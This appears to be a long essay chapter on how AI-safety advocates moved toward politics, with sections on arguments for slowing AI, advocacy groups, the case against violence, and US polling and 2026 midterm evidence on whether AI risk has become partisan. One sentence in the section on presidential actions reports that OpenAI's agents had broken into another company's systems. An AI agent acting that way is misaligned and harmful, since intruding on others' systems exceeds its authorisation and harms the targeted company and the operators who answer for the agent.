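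Grace agreed with lc that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo", and she offered several explanations. Some people hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Some loved technology and hated to sound like Luddites, or felt it was rude to oppose another person's project. Some heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage or terrorism. She also suspected that people tended to treat any force as unlimited, and so dismissed a delay that couldn't last forever as no delay. She warned that she had seen only part of a large community.

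None of these explanations involves the idea that politics damages thinking. The taboo that Grace and lc remembered was against obstructing AI research, and good manners and friendship explain much of it. The no-politics norm may have made lobbying feel even less natural, but Grace didn't name it as a cause.

Most of her suggestions for slowing AI were deliberately ordinary:

- Stop giving one's own career or money to advancing AI, and persuade researchers, funders and chipmakers to do the same.
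- Use negotiation, payment or public criticism with people who don't agree.
- Warn the public through demonstrations of dangerous AI, television, opinion pieces and science fiction.
- Help researchers who already fear their own work to stop together.
- Move money from building larger AI systems to understanding existing ones.
- Agree in advance which results should make a laboratory pause.
- Limit the supply of computing power through regulation and trade.
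- Publish less, perhaps through a journal that checks a result and records who found it first but keeps the details secret.

A programmer could follow several of these suggestions without involving politicians. Grace also argued that such restraint was not unusual. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. The second example is the better comparison with AI, because Grace thought cloning and gene editing could make a country more competitive, while a strep vaccine wouldn't help one country conquer another.

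### Is it a race?

Alexander's first objection assumes that AI development is a race that somebody will win. Grace tested the assumption with a simple game for two sides. Each side owns ten units of wealth and can build a powerful AI for one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other side owns. If both build, neither takes anything. But any building at all brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs each side ten units. These are one side's average results:

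| | The other side doesn't build | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

In this game, each side does best by copying the other. A side that builds while its rival holds back loses one unit on average, but a side that holds back while its rival builds loses ten. Two sides that can talk should therefore be able to agree not to start building.

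With Grace's other numbers unchanged, copying is best when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Building is always better below that range and never better above it. Grace admitted that she had made the numbers up, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If that loss is 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8 percent while the upper limit stays at 90. Someone who thinks extinction much worse than defeat then has a good reason not to start a race, but still has a reason to join one. The reason to join exists only because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful in reality.

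In a more complicated model, Grace let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumed that half of each side's safety work also protected the other. Even when she gave unsafe AI only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and assumed the rival put no effort into safety, the best response was to put all effort into safety, because this made the likely winner's AI half safe. She thought the models were probably not very good, but better than the intuition that a rival's speed is always a reason to hurry.

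### Who is defecting?

Grace also denied that campaigners would be betraying their friends. Many AI researchers thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and in her survey the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. She argued that a push for caution would help these researchers get something they wanted, and that asking a colleague to be careful is not a betrayal because nobody has a moral right to endanger the world. She thought people who feared retaliation from the companies should say so instead of calling their reluctance loyalty.

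This does not answer the practical half of Alexander's objection, which is that a company can shut out people who campaign against it, fairly or not. Grace replied that many people outside the AI safety community also have a stake and could campaign without losing friends at the companies.

She thought these people would be easier to convince than the community expected. A make-up artist in a shop and a taxi driver in Santiago had told her they were worried about AI. Such stories are weak evidence of public opinion, because people tend to agree with a customer, but they count against the belief that only an intellectual elite can follow the argument.

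### The 2023 argument about being unprepared

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's post. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a week later *Time* published Yudkowsky's article. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

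Later that year, a LessWrong member asked why the community had not prepared, years in advance, tools and plans for persuading the wider world. Those who replied were relying on memory and had just been surprised by events, so they may have recalled their earlier reasons selectively.

A volunteer organiser recalled that the community had few people who got things done and many thinkers, who had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged broad outreach. A researcher at an AI company had expected the subject to become mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall. He saw no good way to prevent this, so he concentrated on advising individuals and small groups. He also assumed that the community could gradually ask for more as more people were convinced, and later wished it had prepared some very large requests in advance.

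Others denied that anything had gone wrong. One pointed out that extinction from AI had become a fairly respectable worry, that newspapers had been sympathetic, and that the British government was spending millions on AI safety. He credited this to twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. He thought only someone who shared Yudkowsky's demand for strict treaties could call the result a failure.

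Several people said that criticizing the community for failing to prepare relied on hindsight. They argued that for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and that nobody knew which laws to ask for, so any plan would soon have gone out of date. One commenter asked whether the community should have pulled computer scientists with no talent for public speaking away from research to write a media plan. A member of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, replied that some people had prepared. He had expected a surge of interest, moved much of his time from research to outreach in 2022, and held back a finished paper for months so that it would appear after OpenAI released GPT-4.

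The member who asked the question wondered whether belief in a fast takeoff had made public persuasion seem pointless. Someone answered that it might have played a part but was not the central factor. This exchange supports the strategic explanation less strongly than the institute's statements from 2012 and 2013 do, but the participants were describing a much larger community.

### MIRI changes its priorities

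In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments wouldn't go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later.

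Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time and that its attempts to talk to the public had gone better than expected. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had begun a 2023 Senate forum by asking guests for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of a catastrophe.

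These reasons closely fit the strategic argument, because MIRI changed course when politics began to look more promising than technical work. Bourgon didn't say that MIRI had once feared politics would harm its thinking and no longer did.

The change worried some supporters. One welcomed it but asked whether employees probably recruited for their technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from technical research. A dissenting MIRI employee wanted to keep more of the effort on research that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

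In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Most of the book's readers had probably used an AI, unlike the readers of MIRI's old pamphlet.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to ask Congress directly for strong laws against catastrophic risk, which the Singularity Institute had never done. It drafted a bill that would require licences for developers of the most advanced AI and independent audits of their systems. In two years it held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers.

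The results were modest. Congressional offices accepted the centre's changes to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. The centre endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Congress didn't pass the licensing law. A former employee who wrote about the closure was unsure how much the centre had achieved, because it had been building relationships for later use.

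The centre closed in 2025 when its money ran out. The former employee blamed both the centre and its funders. The centre had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding members left early after disagreements about direction. Funders also set a very high bar for advocacy, partly because they feared that a clumsy group would make AI policy partisan. The centre had tried to avoid this by building relationships with offices in both parties.

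This is some of the clearest evidence that fear of a partisan split affected funding decisions. But it comes from a disappointed applicant, and the funders may have had better reasons to reject this particular group. The former employee's estimate that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety funding also depends on what counts as advocacy.

Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's director, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If he was right, a single half-hour meeting could use up all of that time. Some funders therefore worried that a weak group would crowd out a better one. The former employee thought a good first meeting made a second one easier to get.

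### PauseAI and ControlAI

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group organises street protests and asks volunteers to contact their representatives. In August 2025 its British branch published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary safety promise when it released a new model.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, focused on briefing politicians privately and then asked them to take a public position. In May 2025 its staff member Leticia García published lessons from briefing more than 70 British lawmakers, and the post has 514 points on LessWrong. By December more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but the government had not introduced such a law by the end of the year.

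The method combines private lobbying with open campaigning. Lawmakers can ask naive questions in private meetings, and their public signatures show colleagues that the subject is safe to discuss. But signing carries little risk compared with voting against the government, which can end a lawmaker's career.

In April 2026 ControlAI published a plan for preventing extinction on a budget of $50 million a year. Over two years, that would come to $100 million, the amount Yudkowsky had once imagined raising for a technical project.

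### Law, and why violence would fail

That same month, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a second-hand report on LessWrong, two protest groups, including PauseAI, had already rejected the attacker because of his interest in violence. Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that such attacks were useless as well as wrong.

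He argued that closing one AI company would achieve little, because its researchers would move to others and its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. Closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, not save 5 percent of humanity. He thought only a rule that applied everywhere could work, so he wanted a treaty that would gather all the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

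Yudkowsky admitted that such a treaty rests on force. He distinguished the force of law, which people can predict and avoid by obeying, from an attack that nobody can predict. He had written in a 2023 article that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He now explained that he had been explicit because countries can end up at war when they misjudge what others will do. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments slowed their spread without setting up a world dictatorship.

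He had also changed his mind about politicians since 2001, when he dismissed the idea of Congress regulating AI. In 2026 he wrote that he had told supporters of a national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added limits on chip exports to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that some politicians were far more sensible than the libertarian books he read when he was young had led him to expect.

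Commenters mostly argued about violence. One had reviewed the research on protest and was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones don't. Another objected that successful violent movements rewrite their own history, and that few scholars would want to publish a paper in favour of violence. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main argument, which was based on how the AI industry works.

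### Whether law needs elections

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) asked how anyone expected such a law to pass without a political movement behind it. He thought many LessWrong members were counting on politicians to notice the danger by themselves. He argued that public support was not enough either. Most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, yet it remained illegal under federal law, and the government didn't ban chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, until 2024. In his view, Congress acts reliably only when its members fear losing their seats.

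His marijuana example also counts against his argument, because it shows that elections can be necessary for a law but not sufficient. Supporters of legalisation built a political movement and won votes in many states, but still had not changed the federal law.

Other readers doubted that anyone held the view Kuperman was attacking, and listed many organisations and posts that already engaged with politics. He replied that he had met the attitude often. The readers had a point, since LessWrong in 2026 was full of political strategy. Kuperman also proposed backing a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy. One commenter objected, preferring a 10 percent chance of persuading whichever candidate won to a 1 percent chance of electing an ally. Kuperman answered that a campaign could do both, because candidates pay attention to a subject once it wins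 votes.

### What activism does to a community's thinking

The closest recent argument to the 2007 one came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He feared that a community of activists would lose its curiosity and might come to see every technical advance as a distraction from the real problem, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. He cited people who hesitate to pay for ChatGPT, even though not paying makes almost no difference to OpenAI's income and mainly signals which side they are on.

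Ngo asked people campaigning for a pause to think about how the campaigning would affect their culture, because he believed that people do better research when they enjoy it. He did not ask them to stop. In a 2024 talk in Boston he went further and listed harms he blamed on the environmental movement, including those from its opposition to nuclear power and to golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He feared that AI safety could do similar damage now that it had real influence, but told his audience to discount his claims somewhat.

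Ngo's critics called this a false choice, because a group can accept what activists get right and reject what they get wrong. One critic argued the reverse, that researchers made pleasant but slow progress while activists built the kind of coalition that moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Ngo conceded that climate activists had done this well, but thought money would speed up safety research much less than it had solar power.

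Neither side had measured whether people who join campaigns become worse at judging technical results than colleagues who don't, or whether the same happens to people who join AI companies. One commenter remembered thinking much better of advertising after starting work at Google, and slowly becoming more cynical about it after leaving. If a salary can change people's views as much as a protest can, trying to influence AI companies from the inside also puts clear thinking at risk.

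### The charge that campaigners sped AI up

Landau-Taylor argued in January 2025 that people who warned about AI had done more than anyone to accelerate it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at a Singularity Institute event, and Tallinn was another early investor. OpenAI was founded after the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2021 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, citing safety as a reason. Landau-Taylor expected the next round of warnings to backfire in the same way. He wrote that if governments come to believe AI will decide the future, they will build it for their armies.

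The connections are real, but it is harder to show what would have happened without them. Sutskever had helped produce a famous breakthrough in image recognition at the University of Toronto in 2012, before OpenAI existed, and Google was already hiring researchers like him. The race might have started without the warnings, but some years later.

Most of these examples are also failures of private persuasion. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk heard about AI at private meetings or through personal contacts, and they had the money to build it. A voter who hears the same warning can't start an AI company, but can ask for a law. Landau-Taylor's history is therefore a stronger argument against telling investors that AI is powerful than against telling the public that it is dangerous. But his prediction about armies applies to public campaigns too, and Muehlhauser had worried about the same thing in 2012.

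Landau-Taylor also recalled asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might speed up the research. He says both agreed this was plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one critic's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier. If it is accurate, the risk of starting a race did not stop the two from seeking attention.

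### More advocates, and more allies

By mid-2026 some people thought the community was still doing too little politics. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI, argued this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* and admitted he had an interest in the conclusion. He counted about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

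He also counted 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent of the total, who had publicly discussed either human-level AI or losing control of AI. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. He reported that the number was doubling every five and a half months, but that rate can't describe the whole period, because a steady rise from three members to 40 would mean doubling about once a year. He thought only about three of the 40 were willing to push for safety even if it hurt them.

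He thought repetition mattered more than new research. In one study, a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities will probably need to hear about a danger several times, from people who don't work together. Funders may therefore be wrong to refuse to support a second group because the first already covers the subject.

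In the 2023 debate, one LessWrong member guessed that an openly anti-AI movement could attract millions of people who simply didn't want the technology. Landau-Taylor observed that people worried about extinction disagreed over whether to work with people who opposed AI for other reasons. Some dismissed them as Luddites, while others favoured alliances of convenience with groups such as the Hollywood unions, which oppose AI that replaces their members. A union could abandon the alliance as soon as studios promised to protect its members' jobs, because that would solve its problem without reducing the danger of extinction.

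According to the head of CeSIA, about ten organisations, most of which had called publicly for "red lines" that AI must not cross, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The organisations feared that officials would stop reading if the submission mentioned a danger the officials didn't believe in, so the final text named no specific risk. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to have the risks included, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

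## Whether AI risk has become partisan, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American politicians have argued about AI in Congress, in state capitals and on the campaign trail, so the subject is now politicized. But the older fear was that it would divide people along party lines. Polls, laws and the November 2026 midterm elections provide evidence of how far that has happened.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the gap between how the two parties' voters answer a question. Suppose someone takes a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and guesses each person's party from their answer. If the parties agree, the guesses will be right half the time, and each 10 points of gap adds 5 points to that success rate. Pew's 2022 question about climate change had a 55-point gap, so guesses based on it would be right more than three-quarters of the time.

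Party leaders can divide on an issue before or after their voters do. Their votes, orders and laws are better evidence of their positions than their speeches. Those positions also matter because voters take cues from party leaders.

Each party may also be divided. If 90 percent of Democrats and half of Republicans want a law, the gap is 40 points, but there may still be enough Republican support to pass it. This matters for AI because most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

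### Voters and the danger of extinction

Most polls about AI cover jobs, daily life or data centres. Few cover extinction, and the wording of their questions varies.

Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer in August 2023 when YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said it could.

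A difference has appeared since then. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Gaps between liberals and conservatives are usually wider than gaps between Democrats and Republicans, because both parties include moderates.

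The gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried about extinction. Conservatives were about as worried in 2026, after three years of open letters, protests and bestselling books, as they were in 2023. People who feared polarization had expected instead that half the country would come to dismiss the danger, as many Republicans did with global warming.

A Politico poll of 2,064 people, taken from 13 to 15 September 2026, asked them to choose among several levels of AI risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by how people voted in 2024. On both the left and the right, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right saw a significant risk, while 29 percent on the left and 27 percent on the right saw a moderate one. In total, about 72 percent on the left and 61 percent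 on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

If the poll had about 700 people on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points, so the 11-point difference is probably real. It is still small compared with the climate gap, and the two sides differ mostly in how large they think the risk is.

Even the answers to these questions are ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent may be more concerned about it than someone who puts it at 20 percent but has decided not to think about it. Liberals may have become more concerned because they consider AI more dangerous, or because they distrust the president who would have to deal with it. Part of the difference may not be about AI. In another YouGov survey, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race.

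### General concern, jobs and speed

Pew Research Center has the longest series of polls by party, though its question is much broader. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these shares of people who were more concerned:

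| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats +7 |

In 2021, when hardly anyone was campaigning about AI, the gap between the parties was twice as large as in June 2026. The old gap had closed and a smaller one had opened in the opposite direction, so a reader who saw only the latest figures might wrongly conclude that AI had just begun to divide the parties.

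Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and hardly changed among moderates in either party. The way the gap reversed is more worrying than its size, because issues usually start to become partisan among the most committed supporters, who pay the closest attention to what their side thinks.

Expectations about jobs have changed in a similar way. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the share of Democrats had risen to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans had barely changed, at 68 percent. Large majorities of both parties now expect job losses.

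Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. In that poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 58 percent of people on the left and 44 percent on the right wanted to pause AI development to reduce its risks.

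Republicans and Democrats still want many of the same things from government on AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to the economy and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

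The next table compares the main results with the climate figures. For the questions on extinction and a pause, the columns compare either liberals with conservatives or the two sides' 2024 voters, as described above. The last column gives the stranger's success rate in a room split equally between the two sides.

| Question | Date | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
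| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 2026 | 75% | 68% | 54% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 56% |
| Pause AI development | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 59% |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 61% |
| Climate change is a major threat | 2022 | 78% | 23% | 78% |

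### Polls that found no party difference

Several surveys found almost no partisan gap. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84.2 percent of Republicans, 85.2 percent of Democrats and 86.8 percent of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting on a YouGov poll from mid-September, concluded that views did not closely follow partisanship.

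These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. If a question counts everyone who sees AI as at least "somewhat" risky, about 85 percent of each party will agree, which hides any difference in how strongly they feel. The gaps between parties appear when pollsters ask how dangerous AI is or whether people support a particular remedy.

### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has the advantage with voters on AI that one party has on many partisan subjects. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 20 percent of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19 percent chose Democrats, while 33 percent said neither was good at it. The AP-NORC poll found much the same six months later, with 23 percent trusting Democrats more, 21 percent trusting Republicans more and 39 percent trusting neither. Only about half of each party's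 supporters thought their own party would do better.

Fox News (2026) found in April that 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent chose the Republicans. Only about 3 percent chose neither, so voters were probably choosing the party they generally preferred.

Trust in government seems to depend on who is running it. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that Republican and Democratic voters were equally concerned about AI but differed widely in whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Donald Trump had been president for a year by then, and many Democrats would distrust his administration on any subject. Among the whole public, 67 percent disapproved of his handling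 of AI.

### What presidents have done

The clearest division between leaders is over federal regulation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

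Trump kept to this position when AI risk became front-page news. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. That month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. He argued that a slowdown would help China. The same month, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

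On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so Trump could accept a small part of what safety campaigners wanted without supporting a law. No member of Congress had to vote on it, so it is no evidence of how the parties would divide over binding rules.

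### Congress and the states

Votes in Congress give a different impression. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrats in favour. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington.

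Neither vote is a good measure of opinion about AI. House members were voting on a bill that also covered taxes, health care and much else, and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had not known the AI clause was in it. In the Senate, even Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, voted to remove it once he knew it would fail. Blackburn was also defending a Tennessee law, unrelated to extinction, that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

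Before the Senate vote, seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the clause, which many Republicans in Washington wanted to keep. Governors of both parties like their states to make their own laws, so the dispute was partly between the states and the federal government.

The main state laws on catastrophic AI risk come from Democratic-led states. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law in September 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. But Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed that bill, while Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it.

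Some Republicans have gone further than most Democrats. In September 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to government testing. A year later Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the July attack, Axios reported. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida argued for state AI rules and against Trump's attempts to override them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

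Trump and most Democratic leaders are far apart, but senators and governors divide much less consistently along party lines. A Republican senator who wants binding AI safety rules must disagree with a Republican president, and several have done so publicly.

### Divisions among each party's voters

Republican voters are more divided than Democratic ones over slowing AI down. In the Politico poll, 44 percent on the right wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue. On the left, 58 percent wanted a pause and 28 percent did not.

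Trump or his successor might persuade the undecided Republicans that a pause is a Democratic idea, or a Republican who worries about AI could win a primary with the votes of the 44 percent. A Republican candidate in 2026 who worries about climate change has far fewer sympathetic voters to appeal to.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and its main donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other people worried about AI safety.

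Neither network belonged to one party. Leading the Future had separate committees for helping Democrats and Republicans, and the founders of Public First were Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
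| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The success rates are weak evidence of which network had more influence. A committee that backs 40 certain winners and loses seven of eight close races also ends up with 41 winners out of 48. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's spending. The industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spread its money among many candidates in safe seats.

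The networks' fiercest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. In North Carolina, Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat a more left-wing challenger in the primary. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had proposed a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks.

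Defeating Bores led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned donation of $25 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge tracked the spending for The Intercept and described a bipartisan backlash that made the AI committees change tactics. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Sledge's analysis of federal election filings found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October.

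One late exception was the South Carolina Senate race, covered in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit puts the industry's spending on the Republican Darline Graham at more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts it at $4.8 million and names a newer committee linked to Leading the Future. Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

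The donors' other gifts were more one-sided. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. Voters who heard about this money could reasonably conclude that the AI industry sided with Republicans, however neutral the AI committees tried to seem.

Candidates who took the industry's money did not always adopt its views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

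### What voters decided in November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links some of their victories to anger about data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

Polls differed on how much AI affected people's votes, depending on how pollsters asked. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

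Both results can be correct. Someone who voted mainly because of food prices will choose food prices if a pollster asks for one reason. If the pollster then asks about data centres, the same person may call them a major factor too, because they raise electricity bills. AI was an additional reason for many voters and the main reason for very few.

The risk of extinction mattered even less to voters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Although 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 percent listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Kuperman had argued that Congress acts reliably when its members fear losing their seats. The poll suggests that few members had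 reason to fear losing them over extinction.

### Data centres and the Democratic advantage

Democrats and Republicans differed more over data centres than over most questions about AI risk. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities. When people explained why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry.

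The researchers also found that 48 percent of those opponents planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but people may have come to dislike data centres because Democratic politicians were attacking them.

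Trump strongly supported data centres, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one in their area and still voted mostly for Republican candidates. This suggests that party loyalty alone did not decide opinions about AI.

Some Republican politicians moved towards their voters' views. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, then announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, attacked the change as "in name only", and Abbott lost the election. The loss can't be blamed on data centres alone, since Democrats did well almost everywhere and voters were more worried about the economy. But his change of position shows how an issue can avoid polarization, because candidates of both parties have a reason to offer what most people in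 both parties want.

There is also reason to expect the division to widen. Climate Power, which usually campaigns on climate change, announced that an exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group has an interest in that result, but if Democrats believe it, they will keep using data centres against Republicans. Environmental groups could also make AI look like part of the climate debate.

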